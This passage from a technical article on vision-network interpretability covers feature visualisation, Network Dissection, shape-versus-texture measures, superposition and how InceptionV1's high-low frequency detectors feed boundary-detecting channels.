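where the sum runs over all positions in the activation map. The penalty $R$ is large for images with unwanted properties, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Any smoothing here acts on the input image and leaves the activation map alone.

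An image optimized to activate a feature is mostly noise and fine, meaningless patterns unless a penalty or some other constraint is applied. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attribute this partly to strides and pooling, which create checkerboards in the gradient. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same problem and uses the random transformations from *Feature Visualization* to reduce it.

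Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Black and white stripes one pixel wide change at every pixel, while stripes eight pixels wide change at every eighth pixel and incur an eighth of the penalty. Blurring the image after each optimization step also favours broad patterns. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves about 1% of the contrast in one-pixel stripes, but about 93% in a smooth pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that penalties like these suppress real edges along with noise.

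Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each optimisation step. After a shift, a broad pattern still activates the channel, but a fine pattern that has to line up with the network's strides does not. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, then scaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again by up to 8 pixels. The researcher's choice of transformations therefore partly determines the scale of the pattern in the finished visualisation.

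### Why whole channels produce repeated patterns

The two-weight edge filter shows why optimising a whole channel tends to produce something like texture. Suppose the filter runs along a row of eight pixels with values between 0 and 1, subtracting each pixel from the one to its left and then applying a ReLU. The response at one position is largest when a white pixel has a black pixel to its right, whatever the other six pixels are. The sum over all seven positions is largest when the row is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which gives a total of 4, compared with 1 for a single edge.

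The visualisation of this edge detector is a patch of stripes because every position adds to the total and the same local pattern activates the detector at each one. In a real network, copies of an eye or a curve can tile the image for the same reason. If the objective is the activation at a single position, pixels outside that position's receptive field don't affect it, so further copies there don't increase the objective. Copies can still appear inside a large receptive field if they increase the response.

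A penalty can reverse the result. If total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours, the stripes score $4-7\lambda$ and the single edge scores $1-\lambda$, so the stripes score higher only when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. When $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1, the highest-scoring row goes from white to black only once. The same filter would therefore look like a texture detector in a picture made with a low $\lambda$ and like an edge detector in one made with a higher $\lambda$.

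*Feature Visualization* also describes a unit whose picture suggested shape but which turned out to respond mainly to texture. A simple visualisation of the unit, number 143 in layer mixed4a, looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. A second visualisation produced several images at once and rewarded differences between their Gram matrices. Some of these images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

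### How far can feature visualisations be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes visualisations in the same way as photographs. They made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using the final units of Inception-V1, each of which stands for one class. They then compared the activations that these images produced in every layer with those produced by photographs that the network classified correctly.

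The similarity measure was a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose only in the last third.

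Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network processes visualisations differently just because they look strange. They used photographs from two other datasets, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the network's responses to photographs of the same class in those datasets were still more alike than its responses to visualisations and ordinary photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, though visualisations may be much further from normal photographs than those datasets are.

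The test covers only units in the last layer of one network, so it doesn't directly test a texture channel in a middle layer. It also compares whole layers position by position, so a difference in layout lowers the score even if the same channels are active. A picture tiled with cat faces might score poorly partly for that reason.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can fake its visualisations. They added a small classifier that told visualisations from photographs with 99.49% accuracy, and used it to switch units between two behaviours. The units then showed arbitrary pictures when visualised, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The result matters for audits, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such units.

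Their mathematical argument applies more widely. Knowing which images maximise and minimise a function generally isn't enough to determine its values for other images. For instance, one channel might respond to any edge and another only to repeated stripes, yet the same striped image could maximise both. The proofs concern the worst case, so a visualisation may still be informative about a particular unit. In experiments from 2021 that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people who had seen visualisations predicted better than chance which of two photographs would activate a unit, but they did better still after seeing strongly activating photographs.

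*Feature Accentuation* replies with a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. It strengthens the chosen feature while a penalty keeps the activations in an earlier layer close to those of the original photograph. The paper agrees that conventional visualisations follow unnatural paths through the network, but finds that its own images follow natural ones. On average, these images were closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. This is encouraging, but the penalty directly favours natural activations, so the result is partly built into the method.

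Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) changed the objective itself in *VITAL*. They observed that a repeated pattern appears as an unusually large number of high activations in a channel, so their method adjusts the image until the distribution of values in each channel matches that of real reference images. They compared it with the 2017 approach and with a later method by Fel, Boissin and colleagues. That later method, described in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at that of a typical image.

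ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the VITAL images to the intended class, compared with 21% of the images from the 2017 approach and 29% of those from the method of Fel and colleagues. A separate model, CLIP, recognised 67% of the VITAL images, close to its 69% on real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also found the VITAL images easier to interpret.

A recognisable picture may still be unfaithful, because some of what makes it recognisable comes from the reference images. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues use the image crops with the highest average activation as references, which reintroduces smoothing. An edge filter has a higher average activation on a striped shirt than on the edge of a door, so the selected crops would show stripes, and the finished picture probably would too.

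### Checks on a smoothed map

The first step in checking a smoothed map is to look at the original values at their own resolution. A 7 × 7 map should appear as 49 flat squares, with a scale that gives the actual activations. Watching the map while changing the image also helps. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced a tool that displays activations live from a webcam. With such a tool, you can cover a dog's ear and see whether the bright area over its neck disappears.

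The next check is to change the width of the smoothing. If a square averaging window is already larger than the details in the map, doubling its width cuts the peak from an isolated spot to a quarter and the peak from a thin line to half. The middle of a large, evenly active region hardly changes. An edge filter on a striped shirt also passes this check, so passing it does not establish that a feature detects texture.

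A final check is to compare the map with one from a random filter on the same image. One simple way to make a random filter is to shuffle the trained filter's weights, which keeps their sum and overall size. Both maps should use the same ReLU, smoothing and colour scale. For a filter deep in the network, the earlier layers should be randomised too, because their features are also learned.

The shared colour scale keeps the difference between the original filter and the shuffled one visible. With a bias of zero, the filter −1, 2, −1 has an average response of 1 on one-pixel stripes, and the shuffled filter 2, −1, −1 has an average response of 0.5. Both smoothed maps are flat, so they would look identical if software scaled each one to its own maximum.

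## How can a filter be tested for responding to texture rather than shape?

An edge filter can pass every check on a smoothed map because it responds throughout a striped shirt. To test whether a channel responds more to texture than to shape, researchers need to measure its response to each without the other. The two best-known automatic methods only partly measure this. One labels single channels, and the other divides a whole layer between shape and texture.

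### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled channels by comparing their activation maps with a large set of annotated images called Broden. The annotations mark colours, materials, parts and objects pixel by pixel. They also include 47 textures, such as "chequered", but each texture label applies to a whole image. For each channel, the algorithm works as follows:

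1. Run the network on every image and find the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches that level.
4. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
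5. Keep the concept with the highest ratio, and call the channel a detector for it if the ratio is above 0.04.

If $M_k$ is the area marked for channel $k$ and $L_c$ is the area labelled with concept $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}.$$

The sums cover only images with at least one label of the same category as $c$, so for a texture, only the texture images count. If the channel marks a fraction $a$ of the texture's pixels, and an area in images of other textures equal to $f$ times the texture's own area, the score is $a/(1+f)$.

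For example, suppose a channel marks 10% of one texture and 0.5% of each of 46 others, all of equal size. Then $f$ is 46 × 0.005 = 0.23, and the score is 0.1/1.23, or about 0.08. The channel passes with twice the required score, although it left 90% of the first texture unmarked. With the same $f$, marking 5% of that texture would have been enough to pass.

A texture label is therefore evidence that a channel responds more to one texture than to others. It is much weaker evidence that the channel responds more to texture than to shape, because the texture score leaves out responses to photographs of objects. For example, the two-weight edge filter is active at half the positions in one-pixel stripes. If those responses were above the threshold, the filter could easily qualify as a stripe detector, and its score wouldn't drop if it also responded to the edge of every door in the object photographs.

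Broden also has no labels for shapes such as curves, so a curve detector can only get a label for something else, or none. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel scores badly if it matches a concept that is missing from the data.

### Do the labels describe the channels?

Bau and colleagues checked their labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each channel, they showed people 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the results down by type of channel. The table covers only channels for which people had already found a valid description, and gives the percentage of ratings that were favourable.

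| Layer | Interpretable channels | Of these, texture channels | All automatic labels | Automatic labels, texture channels | Human descriptions, texture channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 19 | 37% | 26% | 68% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 53 | 56% | 58% | 81% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64 | 54% | 42% | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 72 | 59% | 54% | 81% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 23 | 71% | 39% | 96% |

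Texture channels are most common, as a share, in the second layer. By the fifth, they are outnumbered by object channels, of which there are 114. The automatic labels also get better with depth overall, but not for texture. In the fifth layer, people approved of 96% of the human descriptions of texture channels and only 39% of the automatic ones, so the trouble there isn't that the channels are hard to describe. (With 23 channels, these percentages are rough.)

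In one case, people called a channel in the fourth layer a window detector, while the algorithm matched it to the texture "chequered". A row of windows on a façade fits both descriptions, so if the highlighted patches all show such rows, they can't distinguish between the two. Testing the channel on a chequerboard and on a single window could reveal which it responds to.

The ratings also depend on the images that activate a channel most. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object that such images represent only the extreme end of a channel's behaviour. They instead use an image generator to make pictures from a label, then measure how often a generated picture activates the channel more than an ordinary photograph does. A useless label should score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. For channels in the output layer, the correct labels are known, and they scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average,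 while random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

Kopf and colleagues used the test to compare newer labelling methods but did not include Network Dissection. Near the end of a ResNet-50, labels from two of the methods scored about 0.95 and those from a third scored 0.44. In a smaller network, scores were generally lower in the early layers, where edge and texture filters are common.

This test has a weakness when applied to texture. It averages each activation map over the whole image before comparing, so it measures local energy. An edge filter labeled "stripes" would probably score well, because pictures of stripes contain more edges than most photographs.

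### Rotating a layer

Is it meaningful to give a single channel a label at all? Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. Mathematically, the replacement is a rotation, so it loses no information. With only two channels, $A$ and $B$, one possible rotation is

$$u=\frac{A+B}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{B-A}{\sqrt2}.$$

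If $A$ responds to fur and $B$ to wheels, $u$ responds to both. But a later layer can still recover $A$ exactly, as $(u-v)/\sqrt2$.

After the rotation, the number of unique detectors (distinct concepts matched by at least one channel) fell by 80%. The original channels therefore match human concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures do, which supports studying them one at a time. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers that follow, scene recognition accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated layer, compared with 51.9% with the original one.

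A count of texture detectors therefore doesn't measure how much information about texture a layer makes available to later layers. A rotation can remove most of the detectors while preserving all of that information, and a network with few texture detectors may still represent texture in combinations of channels.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) traced the special status of single channels to the ReLU. Because a ReLU acts on each channel separately, mixing channels before the ReLU usually has an effect that no mixing after it can undo. The exceptions are reordering the channels and multiplying them by positive numbers.

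They repeated the rotation experiment on ResNet-50, and the number of interpretable channels fell again. It didn't fall in a version they had trained without the ReLU at the end of each block of layers, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no ReLU there. But both networks had far fewer interpretable channels before the rotation. A label on a single channel is therefore more trustworthy when the channel's values come straight from a ReLU.

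### Dividing a layer between shape and texture

*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question without labelling channels. It uses style transfer to repaint each photograph of a single object in five textures. This produces pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, as well as pairs from different object categories that share a texture but not a shape.

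If a channel responds to shape, its activation on one image of a shape pair should predict its activation on the other. Islam and colleagues measure this with the correlation $\rho_i$ of channel $i$ across many pairs. They justify it as an estimate of mutual information, which is the amount that one value reveals about another. If each channel's activations follow a bell curve,

$$\mathrm{MI}(z_i^a,z_i^b)\ge-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_i^2),$$

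where $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ are the channel's activations on the two images. A correlation of 0.6 guarantees at least 0.22 units (nats) of information, while a correlation of 0 guarantees nothing. Activations after a ReLU don't follow a bell curve, because many of them are exactly zero. Islam and colleagues argue that errors in the estimate should cancel out when they compare shape with texture.

The next step converts the correlations into numbers of dimensions. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, write it out clearly. They average the correlations over all $N$ channels, which gives $\bar\rho_{\text{shape}}$ and $\bar\rho_{\text{texture}}$, and add a "residual" for everything else, with a fixed score of 1. A softmax, a function that turns scores into shares of a whole, then divides up the layer:

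$$d_{\text{shape}}=N\,\frac{e^{\bar\rho_{\text{shape}}}}{e^{\bar\rho_{\text{shape}}}+e^{\bar\rho_{\text{texture}}}+e^{1}}.$$

The formula for texture is the same, with $\bar\rho_{\text{texture}}$ in the numerator.

Islam and colleagues report that the 2,048-channel last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 349 dimensions for shape, 692 for texture and 1,007 residual dimensions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced training on stylised images to make networks use shape. When Islam and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way, its last stage had 536 dimensions for shape and 477 for texture.

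Most of that change came late in the network. Training on stylised images barely changed the percentages in the first three of ResNet-50's five stages, but in the last stage it raised the share for shape from 17.0% to 26.2%. Even in the ordinary network, the share for texture fell from 42.2% in the first stage to 33.8% in the last.

### Why 692 dimensions are not 692 texture channels

The formula uses only the average correlation, so its estimate of 692 texture channels doesn't mean that the layer contains 692 channels specialized for texture. The estimate would be the same if half of the channels had a texture correlation of 1 and the other half 0, or if every channel had a correlation of 0.5 and none were specialized.

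Even if both average correlations were 0, the formula would assign 434 of the 2,048 dimensions to shape and 434 to texture. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the reported dimensions imply average correlations of about −0.06 for shape and 0.62 for texture. The shape average can be negative because the two images in a shape pair always have different textures. So "349 shape dimensions" means that, on average, a channel's response to one version of a photograph was almost useless for predicting its response to another.

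After training on stylised images, the same calculation gives 0.34 for shape and 0.23 for texture. The network therefore changed more than the dimension counts suggest. This is strong evidence that training altered what the layer as a whole responds to, but it doesn't show which channels changed.

Another problem is that the shares have to add up to 100%. If the average correlation for shape stays at 0 while that for texture rises from 0 to 0.5, the number of shape dimensions drops from 434 to 382, although no channel's response to shape has changed.

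Oliveira and colleagues applied the method to 624 networks. Shape took up 18–27% of the layer and texture 21–32%, and networks with more of one had less of the other, with a correlation of −0.91. They conclude that better networks replace texture information with shape information. The formula explains some of that trade-off but not all of it, because the shape and texture correlations could have risen together at the expense of the residual, and they didn't.

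The meaning of "shape" also depends on the pairs. Islam and colleagues define it as the object's silhouette, but two repainted versions of one photograph also share the eyes, the folds of an ear and the layout of the background. A channel that detects any of these could raise the shape correlation. In a follow-up, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images classifies by local shape, so a high share for shape needn't mean that a network has learned whole outlines.

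It also matters whether Islam and colleagues averaged each activation map over its positions before calculating the correlations. They don't say so explicitly, but they state that their comparison across networks used the final representation before the last linear layer. In a standard ResNet-50, that representation consists of the average of each map, so they likely averaged the maps for the last stage.

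Averaging a channel's map over positions can favour texture over shape. If the map is 1, 0, 1, 0 on one striped image and 0, 1, 0, 1 on another, the two maps differ at every position but have the same average. Averaging also makes silhouettes harder to distinguish, because it keeps roughly how much contour there is but not where it runs. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) used the estimator to compare location with object class, but applied it to a ResNet-18's maps before averaging, so its percentages and those for ResNet-50 measure different things.

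Islam and colleagues compared their results with those of Network Dissection. In ResNet-50's last stage, their method attributed 692 dimensions to texture, while Network Dissection found 499 texture detectors, a count that includes detectors of materials and colours. Both methods generally gave lower numbers for deeper ResNets and higher numbers for BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 that process only small image patches. However, Network Dissection's count dropped for the BagNet with the smallest patches. This agreement is some reason to trust both methods for comparing networks, but Islam and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers depend on choices such as the residual score and the 0.04 cut-off.

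### A controlled test for one channel

A researcher can test a channel by taking photographs that activate it strongly and changing one property at a time. One set of images keeps the texture statistics but scrambles the arrangement, for instance by matching Gram matrices as Gatys and colleagues did. Another set keeps the shape and removes the texture, as in plain silhouettes and line drawings. The researcher has to interpret the responses to both sets together.

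| Scrambled texture | Silhouettes and line drawings | What the responses support |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | The channel is selective for texture |
| Weak | Strong | The channel is selective for contours or shape |
| Strong | Strong | The channel detects a detail found in both, such as an edge |
| Weak | Weak | The channel needs texture and shape together, or something else that both sets lack |

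The two-weight edge filter belongs in the third row, and a real fur detector should belong in the first. If a channel belongs in the second row, dividing the image into a coarse grid and shuffling the squares helps to tell whether it responds to local or global shape. An ear detector should still respond to the shuffled image, but a detector of whole outlines shouldn't.

These comparisons should use the strongest response in each map as well as the average. A silhouette has far fewer edges than a patch of fur, so the average alone would make an edge filter appear to respond more to texture than to shape. The images should also have similar brightness and contrast, or a weak response to a line drawing may only mean that the lines were faint.

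Scrambling an image can add new features. Cutting an image 224 pixels wide into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the squares creates up to 2,240 pixels of artificial border, and an edge filter may respond to all of it. Using Gram matrices to scramble the image avoids the cuts but keeps pieces of the object intact. For example, a scrambled image of a dog may still contain a complete eye, which makes it a poor control for an eye detector.

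If a supposed texture channel responds strongly to a silhouette, that is direct evidence against the claim that it needs texture. A weak response is harder to interpret, because silhouettes look unlike anything in ImageNet and earlier layers might process them badly.

Stripes allow a more precise test. By varying their width and angle, a researcher can plot a tuning curve, which relates the strength of a response to one property of the stimulus. Suppose the stripes vary smoothly between black and white. At the best alignment, the two-weight filter's response to vertical stripes with a period of $p$ pixels is

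$$R(p)=\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{p}\right).$$

The filter's response is 1 for stripes with a period of 2 pixels, 0.71 for a period of 4 and 0.38 for a period of 8. Turning the finest stripes by 60 degrees lowers the response to 0.71, and turning them by 90 degrees lowers it to 0.

A plain edge filter has a preferred frequency and orientation, just as a texture detector might. The tuning curve shows which stripes activate the channel, but it can't establish that stripes are necessary, because this filter also gives a response of 1 to a single edge.

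The two differ in the number of repetitions. The table applies this distinction to the edge filter and to the two later filters from the first section, one that subtracts neighbouring columns and one that averages over a 10 × 10 window. The borders are two pixels apart, and each value is the response centred on the middle border.

| Filter | 1 border | 3 borders | 5 borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
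| Later filter that subtracts neighbouring columns | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Later filter that averages over a window | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Only the averaging filter responds more as the pattern repeats. Repetition doesn't change the edge filter's response, and the subtracting filter responds only to an isolated border.

A filter whose response grows with repetition might still detect only one particular arrangement, such as three borders at exactly the right spacing. Texture, by definition, doesn't depend on the exact positions of its elements, so the last step is to move the borders at random. The averaging filter's response stays at 0.5 as long as five borders remain in its window. If a channel in a real network behaved this way for many patterns and positions, and responded little to silhouettes, that would be good evidence that it is selective for texture, but it wouldn't show how later layers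 use the channel.

### Channels that respond to several things

All of these tests are harder to interpret if a channel responds to more than one kind of thing. Bau and colleagues found a channel that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets, in a GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) trained to recognise scenes. They regard these as generalisations, since the things in each pair look somewhat alike. Olah and colleagues describe a channel in an InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet that responds to things with no obvious resemblance: cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such channels polysemantic.

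Network Dissection keeps only a channel's highest-scoring label, which hides its responses to anything else. A channel that scores 0.08 for a texture and 0.07 for an object counts as a texture detector. A controlled test can also miss a second response. If a channel responds to both fur and car wheels, but the researcher builds the test only from photographs of dogs, the channel will look like a pure fur detector.

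One explanation is that a network represents more features than it has channels, so several features have to share each channel. This is known as superposition. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) sets it out as a linear model, for neurons in a different kind of layer from a convolutional one:

$$\mathbf h(x)=\sum_r z_r(x)\,\mathbf v_r.$$

Here $\mathbf h(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $z_r(x)$ is the strength of feature $r$, and $\mathbf v_r$ describes how that feature is spread over the neurons. The score for how well a neuron isolates a feature is the feature's contribution to the neuron's variance divided by the interference from everything else. If fur accounts for 60% of a channel's variance and wheels for 40%, fur scores 1.5 and wheels score at most 0.67. Only one feature per channel can score above 1, so if there are more features than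 channels, some features won't score above 1 on any channel.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the mixture. It is a small network that takes the activations $\mathbf h$ from one layer, converts them into a longer list of feature strengths $\mathbf f$, and rebuilds the original activations from that list:

$$\mathbf f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf h+\mathbf b_e),\qquad \hat{\mathbf h}=W_d\mathbf f+\mathbf b_d.$$

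In a common version, training minimises $\lVert\mathbf h-\hat{\mathbf h}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_r f_r$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second penalty. In a convolutional network, $\mathbf h$ can be the values of all channels at one position.

Suppose a layer has two channels. Fur produces the activations (1, 0), a curve produces (0, 1), and the front of a car produces (1, 1), so each channel responds to two things. An autoencoder with only a fur feature and a curve feature could rebuild (1, 1) by using both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A third feature of the same length in the direction (1, 1) could rebuild it alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. If car fronts are common enough, training therefore favours giving them their own feature,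 which distinguishes them from fur even though both activate the first channel.

But a patch of fur with a curve in it would also produce (1, 1), and the autoencoder's feature for the front of a car would activate. The autoencoder's features are guesses about how to divide up the activations, and the division depends on the number of features and the value of $\lambda$. A feature named "fur" still needs to be tested with the same scrambled textures, silhouettes and repeated stripes as a channel. Its strengths across the image also form a map, and smoothing that map can mislead as it does for an ordinary channel.

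## How does the next layer use a filter that responds to texture?

A channel that passes every test of texture selectivity can still help a network find the edges of objects, because its use depends on the weights that the next layer applies to its activation map. Researchers can inspect these weights directly, and in InceptionV1 they have used them, along with other evidence, to sort the 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families of similar detectors.

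### Average and arrangement

A filter in the next layer has a separate grid of weights, or kernel, for each channel it takes as input. At position $p$, the input to the later channel's ReLU is

$$z(p)=b+\sum_c\sum_d w_c(d)\,A_c(p+d).$$

Here $A_c$ is the activation map of the earlier channel $c$, $w_c$ is the kernel for that channel, and $b$ is the bias. The offset $d$ runs over the $n$ positions of the kernel, so $n$ is 9 for a 3 × 3 kernel.

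Let $m_c$ be the kernel's mean weight, and let $r_c(d)=w_c(d)-m_c$ be what remains at each position after subtracting the mean. These remainders add up to zero. The part of the sum that comes from channel $c$ is then

$$\sum_d w_c(d)\,A_c(p+d)=n\,m_c\,\bar A_c(p)+\sum_d r_c(d)\,A_c(p+d),$$

where $\bar A_c(p)$ is the average activation under the kernel. The first term depends only on this average, so rearranging the active cells doesn't change it. A smoothed map shows the same average, exactly so if the smoothing uses equal weights and a window the size of the kernel. The second term depends on the arrangement. It is zero wherever the map is flat, and raising every cell by the same amount leaves it unchanged. All of this is elementary algebra, so it holds for any kernel, trained or random.

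Suppose three of the nine cells under a 3 × 3 kernel have an activation of 1 and the rest have 0. The active cells could form either the middle column or a diagonal. The average is 1/3 in both cases, so the two patterns look the same in a smoothed map, but the next layer may respond to them differently.

| Kernel | Mean weight | Middle column active | Diagonal active | All nine active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
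| 1/3 everywhere | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in the middle column, −0.5 elsewhere | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The two kernels added together | 1/3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With the uniform kernel, the later channel measures how much of the pattern is present. With the second kernel, it detects a vertical line of activity and outputs zero in a region where the earlier channel is active everywhere. InceptionV1 contains something like the second kernel. Its line and curve detectors have to distinguish one strong line from a repeating texture, and they seem to do so through weak negative weights for parallel lines on either side.

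Most trained kernels presumably resemble the third one, which has both parts. Its weights are 4/3 in the middle column and −1/6 elsewhere. The squared weights sum to 5.5, and the mean accounts for only 1 of that, or 18%. Yet when all nine cells are active, the whole response comes from the mean. So whether the average or the arrangement matters more depends on both the kernel and the activation maps the network produces.

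The remainder can also respond to the border of a textured region, which smoothing preserves. A kernel with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives zero in the middle of a patch of fur and a large value where the fur ends. The earlier channel may detect texture well, and its smoothed map may show an even plateau over the fur, but this kernel uses only the plateau's edge.

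### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-documented example in InceptionV1: 15 channels in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through the network. Each responds to a fine pattern (high spatial frequency) on one side of its receptive field and a coarse or smooth one (low spatial frequency) on the other. This contrast typically occurs where a detailed object, such as a hummingbird's head with its tiny feathers or a microphone with its latticework, is in front of a blurred background.

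The channels also respond where there is no object boundary, such as on the text of a watermark, so Schubert and colleagues distinguish them from boundary detectors. Feature visualisations of the channels always showed the same contrast in frequency, even when the procedure rewarded variety.

To measure selectivity, they drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each channel responded only to a limited range of orientations, and the family covered all 360 degrees. The evidence so far concerns response and selectivity.

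The weights suggest that the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a get their orientation by placing channels with no preferred direction side by side, some for fine textures and some for coarse ones. For channel 110, most of the strong weights from the previous layer, conv2d2, come from two groups of channels. One group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors use the same two groups in different spatial patterns, which is evidence against the alternative that mixed3a combines earlier channels that already detect a change of texture in a particular direction.

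Schubert and colleagues checked the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method for approximating a large table of numbers by a few simple components. For detector $k$, the approximation has the form

$$w_k(c,d)\approx u_H(c)\,s_{H,k}(d)+u_L(c)\,s_{L,k}(d).$$

The lists $u_H$ and $u_L$ give each conv2d2 channel's share in a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor, and they can't contain negative numbers. The grids $s_{H,k}$ and $s_{L,k}$ give the spatial weights and can have either sign. The method doesn't label the factors "high" and "low", so Schubert and colleagues tested them on images with one frequency throughout. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and rotating the pattern mostly didn't change the responses.

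In InceptionV1, the clean split into two factors may come partly from the architecture. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the network has a bottleneck that compresses its channels into a much smaller set, a step that resembles the factorisation. But Schubert and colleagues found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, so the architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A texture border in numbers

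The spatial weights of the two factors are close to mirror images, with one exciting the detector where the other inhibits it. Schubert and colleagues also note that columns of the weights show a 1-2-1 pattern like that of the Sobel filter, a standard edge filter in image processing. A simplified detector could apply exact Sobel weights to one high-frequency channel $H$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

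It would apply the same weights with reversed signs to a low-frequency channel $L$. Suppose $H$ is 1 throughout a dog's fur and 0 in the blurred background, while $L$ is 0 in the fur and 1 in the background. With fur on the left and background on the right, $H$ and $L$ each add 4, for a total of 8. Inside the fur, the left column of the kernel contributes 4 and the right column −4, so the total is 0. It is also 0 inside the background. If the fur is on the right, the total is −8, which the ReLU turns into 0.

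In this simplified version, both kernels have a mean of zero, so even strong activation of the texture channel in the middle of the fur doesn't affect the detector. This arrangement is also the filter-rectify-filter design from research on human vision, with the Sobel kernel as the wide filter.

Channel 181 of conv2d2 is an exception because it already responds to a contrast between two textures, so it has a spatial structure of its own. If the detectors used that structure, the weights from channel 181 to mixed3a channel 70 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, along the border. Instead, they have the pattern typical of a high-frequency channel, perhaps with a slight positive bias. Schubert and colleagues suggest that channel 181 may respond more strongly to high frequencies. The next layer appears to use it as one more measure of fine texture, even though it would count as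 a texture-contrast detector in a selectivity test.

### From texture to object boundaries

The next layer, mixed3b, takes the high-low frequency detectors as input. To see which of its channels use them most, Schubert and colleagues ranked the channels by the L2 norm of their weights from all the detectors. Eight of the top 20 channels help detect boundaries, which Schubert and colleagues call by far the main use.

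Eight out of 20 is less than half, and the detectors also feed channels for bumps, divots and shapes that resemble lines or curves, plus at least one channel each for patterns and textures. For example, channel 276 in mixed3b responds to one texture surrounded by another, and has strong weights from both high-low frequency detectors and other texture channels. Later channels can therefore use the same detector to find outlines or recognise textures.

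Channel 345 in mixed3b detects vertical boundaries by combining high-low frequency detectors with detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. It has strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors of both polarities: some respond to fine texture on the left and others to fine texture on the right. This makes sense for a boundary detector, because a dog's fur is to the right of its outline on one side of the body and to the left on the other.

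In the simplified example, adding the outputs of the two opposite detectors gives 8 whichever side the fur is on, and 0 inside the fur. The sum is the size of the difference without its sign, as in full-wave rectification. InceptionV1 does something similar in an earlier layer, conv2d1, which adds edge filters with opposite contrast so that the result hardly depends on which side is dark.

The next layer can also use a texture filter through negative weights. Channel 314 in mixed3b, a double boundary detector, has strong negative weights from some high-low frequency detectors. Schubert and colleagues interpret these weights as a check that a region continues without a break, since a change of texture there would be evidence against the expected shape.

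The conv2d2 channels at the start of this path respond to fine or coarse texture over whole regions. If smoothed, their activation maps would probably look like a clear case of texture detection. Two layers later, the network uses these channels to find where objects end. It may also use them for textures through other connections.

Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, 29% to 33% of the way through each network. They also found some candidates in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. This makes it less likely that these detectors are an accident of one network. But the comparison covers the detectors and how networks construct them, while the detailed evidence about their use comes from InceptionV1.

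### Triangles, fur and dog heads

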